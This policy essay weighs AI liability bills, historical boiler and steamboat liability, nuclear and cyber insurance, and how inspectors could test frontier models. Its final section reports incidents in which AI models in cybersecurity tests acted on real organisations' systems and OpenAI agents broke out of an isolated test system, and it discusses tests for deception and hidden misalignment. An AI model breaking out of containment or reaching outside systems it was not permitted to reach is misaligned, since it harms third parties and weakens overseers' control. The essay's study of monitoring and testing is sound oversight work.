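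By 1 October, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call reports that the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and that criminal penalties for hacking would apply to both. Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Stanciuc describes a lower standard, under which developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. If Roll Call is right, the bill would help the hospital patient mainly by confirming that developers have a duty in such cases.

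The administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Their position would be more convincing if courts had established that existing law covers a case like the hospital attack.

### Bills that treat AI as a product

Hawley had already sponsored a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general or the federal government sue in federal court. Bexis lists four grounds for a claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill covers AI systems generally, so it would treat a small company's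 chatbot like a frontier model.

One clause resembles the 1838 presumption of negligence. According to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a court could infer a design defect, without proof of what it was, if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not caused solely by something else. That would help if a medical system gave someone ten times the correct dose and nobody could explain why. It would help the hospital patient less, because clever criminals can sometimes get around good safeguards.

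Under the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, as its sponsors Durbin and Hawley summarize it, the deployer, the business that used the AI system, would be liable to the victim as if it were the developer when the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. This would give businesses a reason to avoid suppliers that could not pay for an accident. The bill would also void contracts that unreasonably limit liability, and give victims four years to sue from when they discover the harm and its cause.

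The act would apply to lawsuits filed after it passed, including those over earlier harm. Covering earlier harm might compensate more people, but it cannot change how much care developers had already taken.

In March 2026 the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, the Trump America AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes similar claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. A plaintiff who showed that a design was "manifestly unreasonable" would not have to prove that a better one existed. The draft covers financial harm, which could help the hospitals recover their $80 million. After two years, it would also repeal Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. Some opponents of AI liability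 argue that Section 230 already protects AI companies.

The California-based Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, declares frontier models to be products even when companies deliver them as an online service. It also covers a model's outputs, which would remove the *Garcia* difficulty. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider its testing and whether its safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable tricks, a standard that the gang's deception would test well.

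The developer would have to keep its test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behaviour for six years. If it couldn't produce them, the court could assume they were unfavourable to it. A boiler explosion often destroyed the evidence, but a developer can preserve almost everything its model wrote. The rule would therefore remove much of the victim's difficulty in proving a claim, without making careful developers pay for every accident.

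### Strict liability above 100 deaths

The institute's other model bill goes much further. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
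- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The liability falls only on frontier developers, which the bill defines partly by a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Businesses that use the model, universities and ordinary users are exempt from the new liability, though not from existing law. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, the victim can recover full damages from any one of them, and the developers then divide the cost among themselves. A developer that lets people download its model remains liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. Developers cannot avoid liability by showing that the model acted on its own.

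The hospital patient could win even if fewer than 100 people died, provided the twelve hospitals counted as critical infrastructure. That seems likely if they treat much of a state's population and less likely if other hospitals can take over. She would still have to prove causation. The bill leaves open whether a criminal's involvement breaks the causal chain, but the Future of Life Institute plainly wants to cover such cases, since its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives help with a bioweapon as its example.

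That document also argues that victims cannot prove their claims because they cannot see the evidence inside the developers' laboratories. This is a good argument for giving victims access to records, but a weaker one for strict liability. The better argument for strict liability is that it gives developers a reason to take precautions that no court would know to ask about.

The thresholds produce odd results. If an accident injures 499 people and meets none of the other conditions, each of them has to prove fault or a defect, but if it injures 500, none of them has to. The bill also adds up deaths over any twelve months. As worded, it would make a developer whose chatbot caused 100 separate deaths in a year strictly liable for all of them, even if each was an ordinary accident.

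The ARCH Act would do the most good for disasters that kill between 100 and 5,000 people. A developer has too little reason to prevent a disaster it cannot pay for, but a rich developer could pay for disasters in this range. At $10 million per life, 100 deaths amount to $1 billion, and a developer able to pay $50 billion could cover 5,000. Smaller accidents, where strict liability would also work well, would stay under the existing rules unless they disrupt infrastructure or add up to one of the Act's totals.

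In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, whose reported terms include no such death toll. Stanciuc writes that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue, and the hospital patient is a third party. But the draft concerns harm by AI agents, so it may matter whether the model carried out the attack or only wrote code for the gang to run.

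| Proposal | What the patient would have to prove, besides causation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | A defect, carelessness or a broken warranty | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Blackburn's draft | Much the same | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | A defect, with help from the developer's records | Model state bill, July 2026 |
| ARCH Act | One of the catastrophic thresholds | Model state bill, July 2026 |
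| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Reckless design, according to Roll Call | Reported as introduced, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm by the developer's AI, even with reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

None of these appears to have become law. Another federal proposal could stop states from passing some of them. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft of June 2026 that would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That would likely include a state law declaring AI development abnormally dangerous.

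### Bills that would protect developers

A liability shield frees a company from some lawsuits, often only if it meets certain safety duties. Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for some of the worst accidents. OpenAI supported it (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). The bill does not appear to have become law.

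The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), sets thresholds close to the ARCH Act's but would have the opposite effect on liability. It applies when a model causes or materially enables death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it. A developer that had published and followed a safety protocol and published a report on its tests would owe nothing for such harm unless it had caused it intentionally or recklessly.

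The hospital patient would keep her claim because the gang directed the attack. If an agent had shut down the hospitals by itself and seriously injured 99 people, they could all sue for negligence, but if it had seriously injured 100 or more, none of them could sue a developer that had met the conditions. The shield would therefore remove liability for the most harmful incidents.

The conditions are also easy to meet. The developer writes its own protocol, chooses its own danger thresholds and describes what it "may" do when a model reaches them. It can qualify in other ways, including by signing an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for testing. The agency would be an outside examiner, but the text does not require the model to pass its tests. Under the 1838 steamboat law, the owner paid the inspector, but the inspector still had to declare the boiler sound.

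In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a federal liability shield for developers of AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use. NBC News reported that it would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. Her office argued that "unbounded legal risk" discourages innovation even when trained professionals use the tools. This argument is more persuasive for harm from a diagnostic tool than for harm from a cyberattack, since a doctor can check the tool's advice before acting on it.

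On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told a House committee that AI companies were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one, because making creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety. His remarks followed an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling for slower development. But according to Bracken, Amodei requested "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked on voluntary standards. That waiver would cover conversations between competitors and would not excuse anyone from paying a victim. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is better evidence for Bessent's claim that AI companies want a liability exemption.

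### Should compliance protect a developer?

Most of the bills that widen liability would not let a developer escape it by following safety rules. Under the ARCH Act, neither compliance nor any other form of care would affect liability. Under the institute's product bill, following a regulation or voluntary standard "does not by itself defeat liability". This is the usual rule in product cases, and it matches *Swarthout*, where a New York court treated a steamboat's inspection certificate as one piece of evidence. The AI LEAD Act sets no safety steps to comply with, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Blackburn's draft would fine advanced developers at least $1 million a day for refusing federal evaluations, but it would not offer legal protection to those who take part.

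A shield has some advantages. A developer knows in advance what standard it must meet, whereas a jury decides only after the accident, when the danger looks obvious. A shield can also reward a developer for recording its own models' faults, even though those records might count against it in an ordinary lawsuit. For the largest disasters, a shield removes little deterrence. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer's expected liability was only $50 million a year, against $1 billion in expected harm. If officials could secure serious outside testing in exchange for the shield, the public might be safer, although victims would lose their claim to as much as $50 billion after a disaster.

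On the same numbers, the developer would accept a voluntary shield only if its conditions cost no more than about $50 million a year, which is what the protection is worth to it. It would turn down a shield that required the $200 million precaution that halves the risk. A law could require that precaution without offering anything in return.

Weak conditions can even make accidents more likely. In the $500 million example, liability for negligence led the developer to spend $5 million on standard tests, which cut the yearly risk from 4 percent to 2 percent. Suppose a shield required only a published plan that cost $500,000 and prevented no accidents. The developer could save $4.5 million by dropping the tests, and the risk would return to 4 percent. The Illinois bill's exception for recklessness might stop a developer from dropping them, but victims would have to prove recklessness. A shield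 that required the standard tests would avoid this problem, but it would still remove any reason to buy the $12 million programme that reduced the risk to 0.5 percent.

The case against a full shield is therefore stronger while nobody knows which precautions would make a frontier model safe. Under a narrower bargain, a developer that passed demanding outside tests would be exempt from punitive damages but liable for compensation. The hospital patient could still recover the cost of her care, and the developer would still have a financial reason to fix weaknesses the tests missed.

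## Compulsory insurance, insurers who inspect, and caps on liability

A patient who wins damages from a small AI company may find that the company cannot pay. A law could require developers to carry insurance, which would fund compensation for victims and give insurers a financial reason to check developers' safety work. Insurers inspected factory boilers in the nineteenth century with some success, but insurers of computer systems have been much less effective at such checks. In 2026, many insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their policies.

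### How an insurer could make a developer safer

A company that faces liability risks a large, unpredictable bill, and many companies will pay a smaller, regular premium to pass that risk to an insurer. The insurer sets the premium by estimating how likely a loss is and how big it would be. Because it loses money if a customer has an accident, it can gain by inspecting customers, requiring precautions, charging careless customers more and refusing to insure the worst.

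In the earlier example of a $500 million accident, a developer with only $200 million would spend nothing on safety under strict liability. Suppose the law made it insure the full $500 million, and the insurer checked its precautions and charged exactly the expected loss. The premium would be $20 million a year with no precautions, $10 million with the $5 million programme and $2.5 million with the $12 million programme. The $12 million programme, which is the best choice for society, would then also have the lowest total cost for the developer, at $14.5 million including the premium.

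If the insurer cannot check what precautions a developer takes, it has to charge the same premium regardless, and the developer saves nothing by being careful. This is called moral hazard. A rich developer that would have spent $12 million on precautions without insurance might then spend nothing. The $200 million developer was already spending nothing, so insurance would not make it more careless, and its victims would at least get paid.

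A single price for everyone also undercharges careless companies and overcharges careful ones, so it attracts the careless and may lead the careful to drop their cover. Compulsory insurance keeps careful companies insured, but it doesn't give the insurer any more information about what its customers are doing.

### The insurers who inspected boilers

In January 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers set up an association to inspect factory boilers, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Members paid thirty shillings a year per boiler for inspections and advice, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. The association refused to offer insurance because it thought this would encourage carelessness.

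Boiler owners still wanted insurance. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help found an insurance company, which by 1865 covered more than 10,000 boilers. According to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, the association never reached 2,000 boilers in that decade, and in 1864 it gave in and began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

The insurers mainly sold inspection. One company charged twenty shillings a year per boiler, of which seventeen paid for inspection and three for insurance. British insurers visited five times a year and looked inside the boiler once, while French government engineers visited once a year and looked only at the outside. The insurers' inspectors tracked corrosion from visit to visit and proposed repairs.

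Fressoz reports that in the 1860s about 2 in every 10,000 boilers that insurers inspected exploded each year, compared with about 6 in 10,000 in all of Britain. Insurers and associations inspected at most a fifth of British boilers in 1870. If that share held for the decade, the rate for the other boilers was about 7 in 10,000, more than three times the rate for inspected ones.

Some of that gap comes from selection. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that the owners who paid for inspection were the careful ones, whose boilers were already in good order. Later figures offer a rough test of whether inspection itself helped. By the 1880s insurers covered about half of British boilers. If inspection did nothing and careful owners were just more likely to buy it, the national rate should have stayed near 6. If inspection cut the rate from 7 to 2, the national rate should have fallen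 to about 4.5. Fressoz gives 4.9 for 1882 to 1892.

The threefold gap is evidence for inspection, but boilermakers also switched from wrought iron to stronger steel in those years, and nobody knew exactly how many boilers Britain had. In inspection's favor, an act of 1882 required owners to report explosions, so the later count probably missed fewer of them. Inspection probably prevented many explosions, though fewer than the gap suggests.

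Insurers could not shut a boiler down. The chairman of one company told the committee that the company could only refuse to renew a policy, and that some boilers it had turned away kept working, "sometimes with disastrous consequences" in Bartrip's words. Other customers would not stop production long enough for an inspector to look inside. Under compulsory insurance, an owner whom every insurer refused would have had to stop using the boiler.

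The British record provides less evidence about liability. Injured workers seldom won damages, and for much of the century the law discouraged insurance against claims by the public. Owners bought policies mainly to get cheap inspections and to protect their own property. But insurers saw that liability could increase sales, and they lobbied for laws that would hold owners responsible for explosions. The parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection in 1871 but recommended that the owner of a burst boiler should have to prove that the cause was beyond his control, much like the American presumption of 1838. Parliament did not pass the resulting bill. Bartrip thinks private inspection almost certainly delayed government regulation.

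In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866. Fitch gives its early prices in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper from the company's fiftieth year. Insuring a two-boiler plant for $4,000 cost $40 a year at 80 pounds of steam pressure and up to $60 at higher pressures. An owner who wanted higher pressure therefore paid for some of the extra danger. Boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. By Fitch's time, a policy could also cover the owner's liability for deaths and injuries.

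Fitch reprints a count of 178,992 boiler defects that inspectors found in 1915, including 22,077 dangerous ones. If even one in a hundred of the dangerous defects would have caused an explosion, the inspectors prevented about 220 explosions that year. For comparison, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that Hartford counted 170 boiler explosions nationwide in 1880, with 259 deaths.

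But American boilers as a whole stayed dangerous. From 1882 to 1892 they exploded at a rate of 20 per 10,000, four times the British rate. Fressoz judges that Hartford failed to attract customers and reduce the risk as British insurers had, and he partly blames the many cheap boilers in remote sawmills. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880. Hartford's effect remains uncertain because comparable rates for insured and uninsured American boilers are hard to find, but its inspectors could not help sawmills that never bought a policy.

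### A cap at the value of the ship

On 3 March 1851, eight years before Britain's first boiler insurance company opened, Congress limited what American shipowners owed for many losses, including collisions, to the value of the ship and the freight it was earning. The limit applied only if the loss happened without the owner's "privity", meaning his personal involvement or knowledge. He owed nothing for cargo lost in a fire on board, unless he had caused the fire by design or neglect.

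The act did not apply to western steamboats, because its last section excluded canal boats, barges and any vessel "used in rivers or inland navigation". The report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore et al. v. American Transportation Co* describes the Senate debate behind this exclusion. Supporters of the bill wanted American ships to compete with British ones, whose owners already had such a limit. That argument did not apply to the Ohio or the Mississippi, where no British ships competed, and senators from farming states feared for their constituents' cargoes. James Shields of Illinois did not think the western waters had "too many guaranties" for the safety of passengers or freight.

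The Court read the exclusion narrowly. Three Detroit merchants had lost about $3,000 worth of groceries when a steamer burned on Lake Erie, and a first jury had awarded them the full amount. The Court held that the Great Lakes were not "inland navigation", so the exclusion did not apply to the steamer's owners and the merchants recovered nothing.

Congress excluded river vessels from the cap on liability until 1886, so the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852 operated for decades without it.

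The cap could have mattered a great deal, because courts valued the ship after the accident. A worse explosion left a less valuable wreck, so the owner owed less. In the earlier example, a $500 feed pump was worth an expected $1,180 to an owner who had to pay for everyone's losses. If the wreck and freight were worth $2,000, he would owe other people at most that much, and the pump would save him only $200, so he would not buy it.

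An owner who knew that his boat needed a pump might lose the protection, since he would have been personally involved in the fault. That gave him a reason to stay ashore and not ask about the boat's condition.

### Sharing the cost of a nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with a cap. Private insurers would not cover a large nuclear accident by themselves, and electricity companies would not build reactors without cover. The act now has two layers of money for victims:

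- The operator of each large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a small surcharge. With about 95 reactors, this adds more than $15 billion.

The operators' total liability is therefore capped at roughly $16 billion. In a serious accident they give up their main legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Congress has extended the scheme to 2065.

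In 1957, the federal government promised up to $500 million per nuclear accident. For commercial reactors, the operators' shared layer has since replaced that promise. Congress has committed only to consider what more to do if an accident uses up the $16 billion, and victims might have to wait for it to vote them money. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the federal government as backing both layers, which was closer to the truth in 1957.

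The scheme does little to make an operator pay for its own accident. Suppose a company with one reactor causes $10 billion of harm. Its insurer pays $500 million, and the operators of all 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident therefore pays only $100 million, or 1 percent of the harm. It also loses its reactor, which is probably a stronger reason to be careful.

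The shared layer does give reactor owners good reason to watch each other, since the owners of 94 other reactors stand to lose $9.4 billion between them. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits nuclear insurers with plant inspections, safety ratings and better estimates of risk. By his account, in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while a government report estimated once in 20,000, and the insurers' estimate proved much closer. Serious safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold. But a federal regulator with the power to close plants was inspecting the same reactors, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to insurers.

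### Why cyber insurance did little for security

Insurance against hacking and data theft is a closer comparison for AI than boiler insurance is because, like AI insurance, it covers software that changes quickly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that more than two decades of such insurance did little to make customers more secure.

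Their evidence starts with the long questionnaires that insurers relied on to judge customers. These covered whether a company used protections such as encryption but often missed whether it had set them up properly. Insurers then based most premiums on the company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. This is the moral hazard problem from the $500 million example. An insurer that wanted a closer look risked losing the customer to a competitor that asked fewer questions.

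Insurers also did not know which protections worked. Companies did not have to report most attacks. The lawyers insurers hired after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the record helped someone sue. In 2019 and 2020 a surge of ransomware (attacks that lock a company's files until it pays) surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect much the same with AI, where insurers may help customers avoid lawsuits without making their systems safer.

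The main reply comes from people with a financial interest in the answer. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI systems, and Cristian Trout is a research fellow there, though he did his research before joining. Their article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cites insurers who paid for shared safety work that no single customer would have funded. Insurers financed Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested electrical products for fire hazards, and in 1959 they founded an institute that later published crash ratings for cars.

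Trout also thinks cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on a few basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He argues that even crude premiums are somewhat useful because they rise with the amount of business a company does. In the $500 million example, an insurer that could not see the developer's precautions would charge $20 million for each product. The developer would then drop a product that earned only $9 million, which is the right result for society.

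Trout is right that crude pricing can discourage risky products, but it does much less to encourage precautions. The scanning that improved cyber insurance also may not transfer to AI. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by a former executive at a cyber insurance firm, notes that an outsider can check a company's network for weak points but cannot see what an AI agent has permission to do. The article adds that an insurer that finds a weakness and fails to act on it may itself face a claim, so insurers sometimes prefer not to look.

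A boiler inspector had an easier job than an AI insurer has, because he could climb inside, see the corrosion and compare it with last year's, and the boiler did not change its behaviour when he left. Underwriters' Laboratories likewise tested lamps that stayed the same after they were sold. An AI insurer may be able to test a model cheaply, as Trout says, but the results have to predict accidents before the insurer can use them to set a premium.

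Both sides want governments to make companies report more about their risks and safeguards, and insurance for AI probably has to begin with that reporting.

### AI exclusions and the new policies

Most American businesses that use AI still have some cover for it through ordinary policies that don't mention AI. Insurers are moving to remove that cover. According to CSIS, standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use exclusions. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 percent of these requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an accusation alone.

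AIG, another large insurer, has permission to exclude AI but says it has no current plans to do so. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about AI being uninsurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market should grow. CSIS accepts that this may happen but thinks it could take too long; the cyber insurance market took about twenty years to develop.

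The specialist market is still small. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, pays if a customer's AI system falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla, a start-up that sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million per customer for AI errors. AIUC comes closest to Hartford's combination of inspection and insurance. It offers up to $50 million, but the customer must first pass AIUC's own standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter.

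AIUC has a conflict of interest because it makes money from customers who pass its tests, while an established insurer, Beazley, issues the policies. Insurance Thought Leadership warns that test results are no longer independent when the tester also sells the insurance. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had a worse conflict, since they lost nothing if a boiler they had passed blew up, whereas AIUC could lose Beazley's backing if its customers had many accidents.

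Frontier developers have much more at stake than these policies cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, and is paying from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up their own insurers. That can help a developer set money aside, but it adds no outside inspector, because the developer owns the insurer.

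Developers also use contracts to pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Such terms do not bind an injured stranger, but they could leave a hospital that used the model bearing most of its own loss.

### A federal backstop, and how far the money would go

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a scheme for AI catastrophes modeled on the one for nuclear accidents. The outline comes from a July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and brokers, and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation. Private insurance would cover about the first $500 million. A pool funded by the industry would then pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover some of the rest.

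CSIS wants to build this in stages, because nobody yet has the data to set the amounts. The government would first collect reports of AI incidents, including anonymous reports of near misses like those that pilots file, and map which losses insurers refuse to cover. Congress would also have to define exactly what counts as an AI catastrophe. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion claim. (CSIS's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, developed another of its recommendations, licensed private verifiers.)

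The table compares the sums insured with possible harms, using $20 billion for the industry pool. The figures for real disasters come from Trout, and the others come from invented examples given earlier.

| Harm | Cost | AIUC's largest policy ($50 million) | OpenAI's reported cover ($300 million) | Industry pool ($20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve hospitals' lost income | $80 million | 63% | All | All |
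| One large AI accident | $500 million | 10% | 60% | All |
| NotPetya cyberattack, 2017 | About $10 billion | 0.5% | 3% | All |
| AI catastrophe | $1 trillion | 0.005% | 0.03% | 2% |
| Covid-19, United States only | About $16 trillion | 0.0003% | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Trout argues that insurers can help most with rare catastrophes, because large potential losses push them to study the risk and demand safeguards. How hard they are pushed depends on how much they stand to lose. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing the trillion-dollar catastrophe, an insurer with $300 million at stake expects to lose $300,000 a year from it, which would hardly pay for one thorough inspection. With a $20 billion pool, the expected loss would be $20 million a year, enough to employ a serious team of inspectors.

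Even the pool would save only $10 million a year if a developer took the $200 million precaution that halves the risk. The pool could still make the developer pay for the precaution as a condition of cover, but if developers could choose among insurers, they would pick one that didn't require it. Trout proposes a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies own together, or failing that a compulsory pool. Either would make it harder for developers to shop around. But a mutual would be raising its own owners' costs, and with so few frontier developers, two or three could dominate it. AI developers also usually compete with each other more fiercely than reactor owners do.

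Congress could make matters worse by copying the nuclear cap as well. Without a cap, the developer in this example has an expected liability of $50 million a year. Suppose five developers shared the $20 billion pool equally and owed nothing beyond it. Each would pay $4 billion after a catastrophe. Including the $500 million of private insurance, the developer's expected cost would fall to about $4.5 million a year.

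A backstop can affect how much care developers take beforehand even if it never has to pay, which CSIS overlooks when it says that such a backstop would cost nothing. The July report itself warns that federal terrorism insurance, another possible model, works in practice as a subsidy. The government could avoid this by charging for the backstop. In the example, a fair price for covering everything above the first $20.5 billion would be about $980 million a year, falling to about $490 million for a developer that halved the risk. That saving would more than pay for the $200 million precaution. But, as with a tax on AI risk, someone would have to estimate each model's danger in advance and check that the precaution was in place.

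## What an inspector could test in a frontier model

An inspector checking a developer's precautions, for an insurer or a government, needs something to measure. In the hydrostatic test, boiler inspectors measured a single quantity, water pressure. For high-pressure boilers, they raised it to one and a half times the working level to leave a safety margin. Each boiler either held or leaked, and because the water was cold, a leak hurt nobody.

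No test of a frontier model yet combines a measured quantity, a safety margin, a clear pass mark and a way to fail without causing harm. Some tests come close on narrow questions, such as whether safeguards stop known tricks for getting around them. Experts still have to judge whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

### Six methods of inspection

| Method | What the inspector needs | What comes out | What stays unknown |
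|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The model without its safeguards, plus good tools and enough computing time | Scores on dangerous tasks, often beside experts' scores | Whether the skill would lead to real harm |
| Safeguard test | The model as customers get it, and permission to attack it | The share of attacks that get through | Attacks nobody tried |
| Test of tendencies | The final model, realistic tasks and, ideally, its written reasoning | How often it deceives people or exceeds its instructions | Rare behaviour, and behaviour outside tests |
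| Security audit | The company's computers, buildings and staff | A list of missing or broken protections | Whether a skilled thief or disloyal employee could still steal the model |
| Review of a safety case | The developer's written argument that the model is safe, and the evidence for it | An opinion on whether the argument holds | Dangers the argument leaves out |
| Inspection of training and internal use | Logs, incident records and interviews with staff | A list of incidents and broken rules | Anything the records leave out |

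A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. It produces a score, but no formula converts that score into a risk, so nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its score on a virology test rises by half. With a boiler, an engineer can calculate how much stress a given pressure puts on the iron, so a margin of one and a half times has a definite meaning.

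Safeguard tests produce a more useful number, the share of attacks that succeed. But even if 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could be about 1 percent, and at that rate another 300 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could also pass by making its model refuse everything, so an inspector would have to measure how many harmless requests the safeguards block as well. Anthropic deliberately launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked.

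Tests of a model's tendencies can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, a test of 1,000 answers will miss it about nine times out of ten. At that rate, a product that gives 100 million answers a day would do it 10,000 times a day.

These tests can also hurt outsiders. In 9 of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes tests in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Testers can cut a model off from the internet, much as boiler inspectors used cold water instead of steam. But isolation is a less reliable safeguard than cold water was, since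 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test system in July 2026.

A security audit is closer to an ordinary inspection because each protection either works or does not. An auditor can check whether one employee acting alone could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or whether an alarm sounds when someone tries. A hostile state could still steal the model from a company that has all these protections.

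### Reading the developer's argument and its records

Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is similar. One of its main claims is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment (aims that conflict with what the company intended) across most of their behaviour. Four narrower arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. The conclusion of each is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

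Four moderately strong arguments can add up to a very strong one, but only if they are largely independent. If all four relied on the same mistaken belief about how models behave when nobody is testing them, they would be worth little more than one. An inspector can look for shared assumptions like this but needs the full evidence, some of which the public version of the report leaves out.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends much fuller documentation of this kind, with aircraft software as one model. It also describes how paperwork can fail, citing research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. A reviewer who reads only what the developer chose to write could miss the same kind of overlooking.

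Internal records help with that problem, if the inspector gets the right ones. After its July disclosures, Anthropic had to add a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests but missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other incidents as serious.

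An outside request for records therefore exposed an incident that the company's own search had missed. But no human inspector could read 9.2 million transcripts. An inspector who used Claude to review Claude's conduct would also have to test how reliably it found incidents, for instance by planting known ones among the records and counting how many it caught.

Kierans and colleagues point out that outside evaluators mostly test finished products, while a company may use its most advanced models internally for long periods without regulators seeing them. Outside evaluators can check how well a developer monitors its own AI agents. METR did this at OpenAI in 2026 and found gaps in the monitoring.

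An evaluator's findings also depend on how much access it has. To judge whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, METR (2026) first used the model remotely, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. It thought full automation unlikely but was not certain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. For its broader view, METR refers readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

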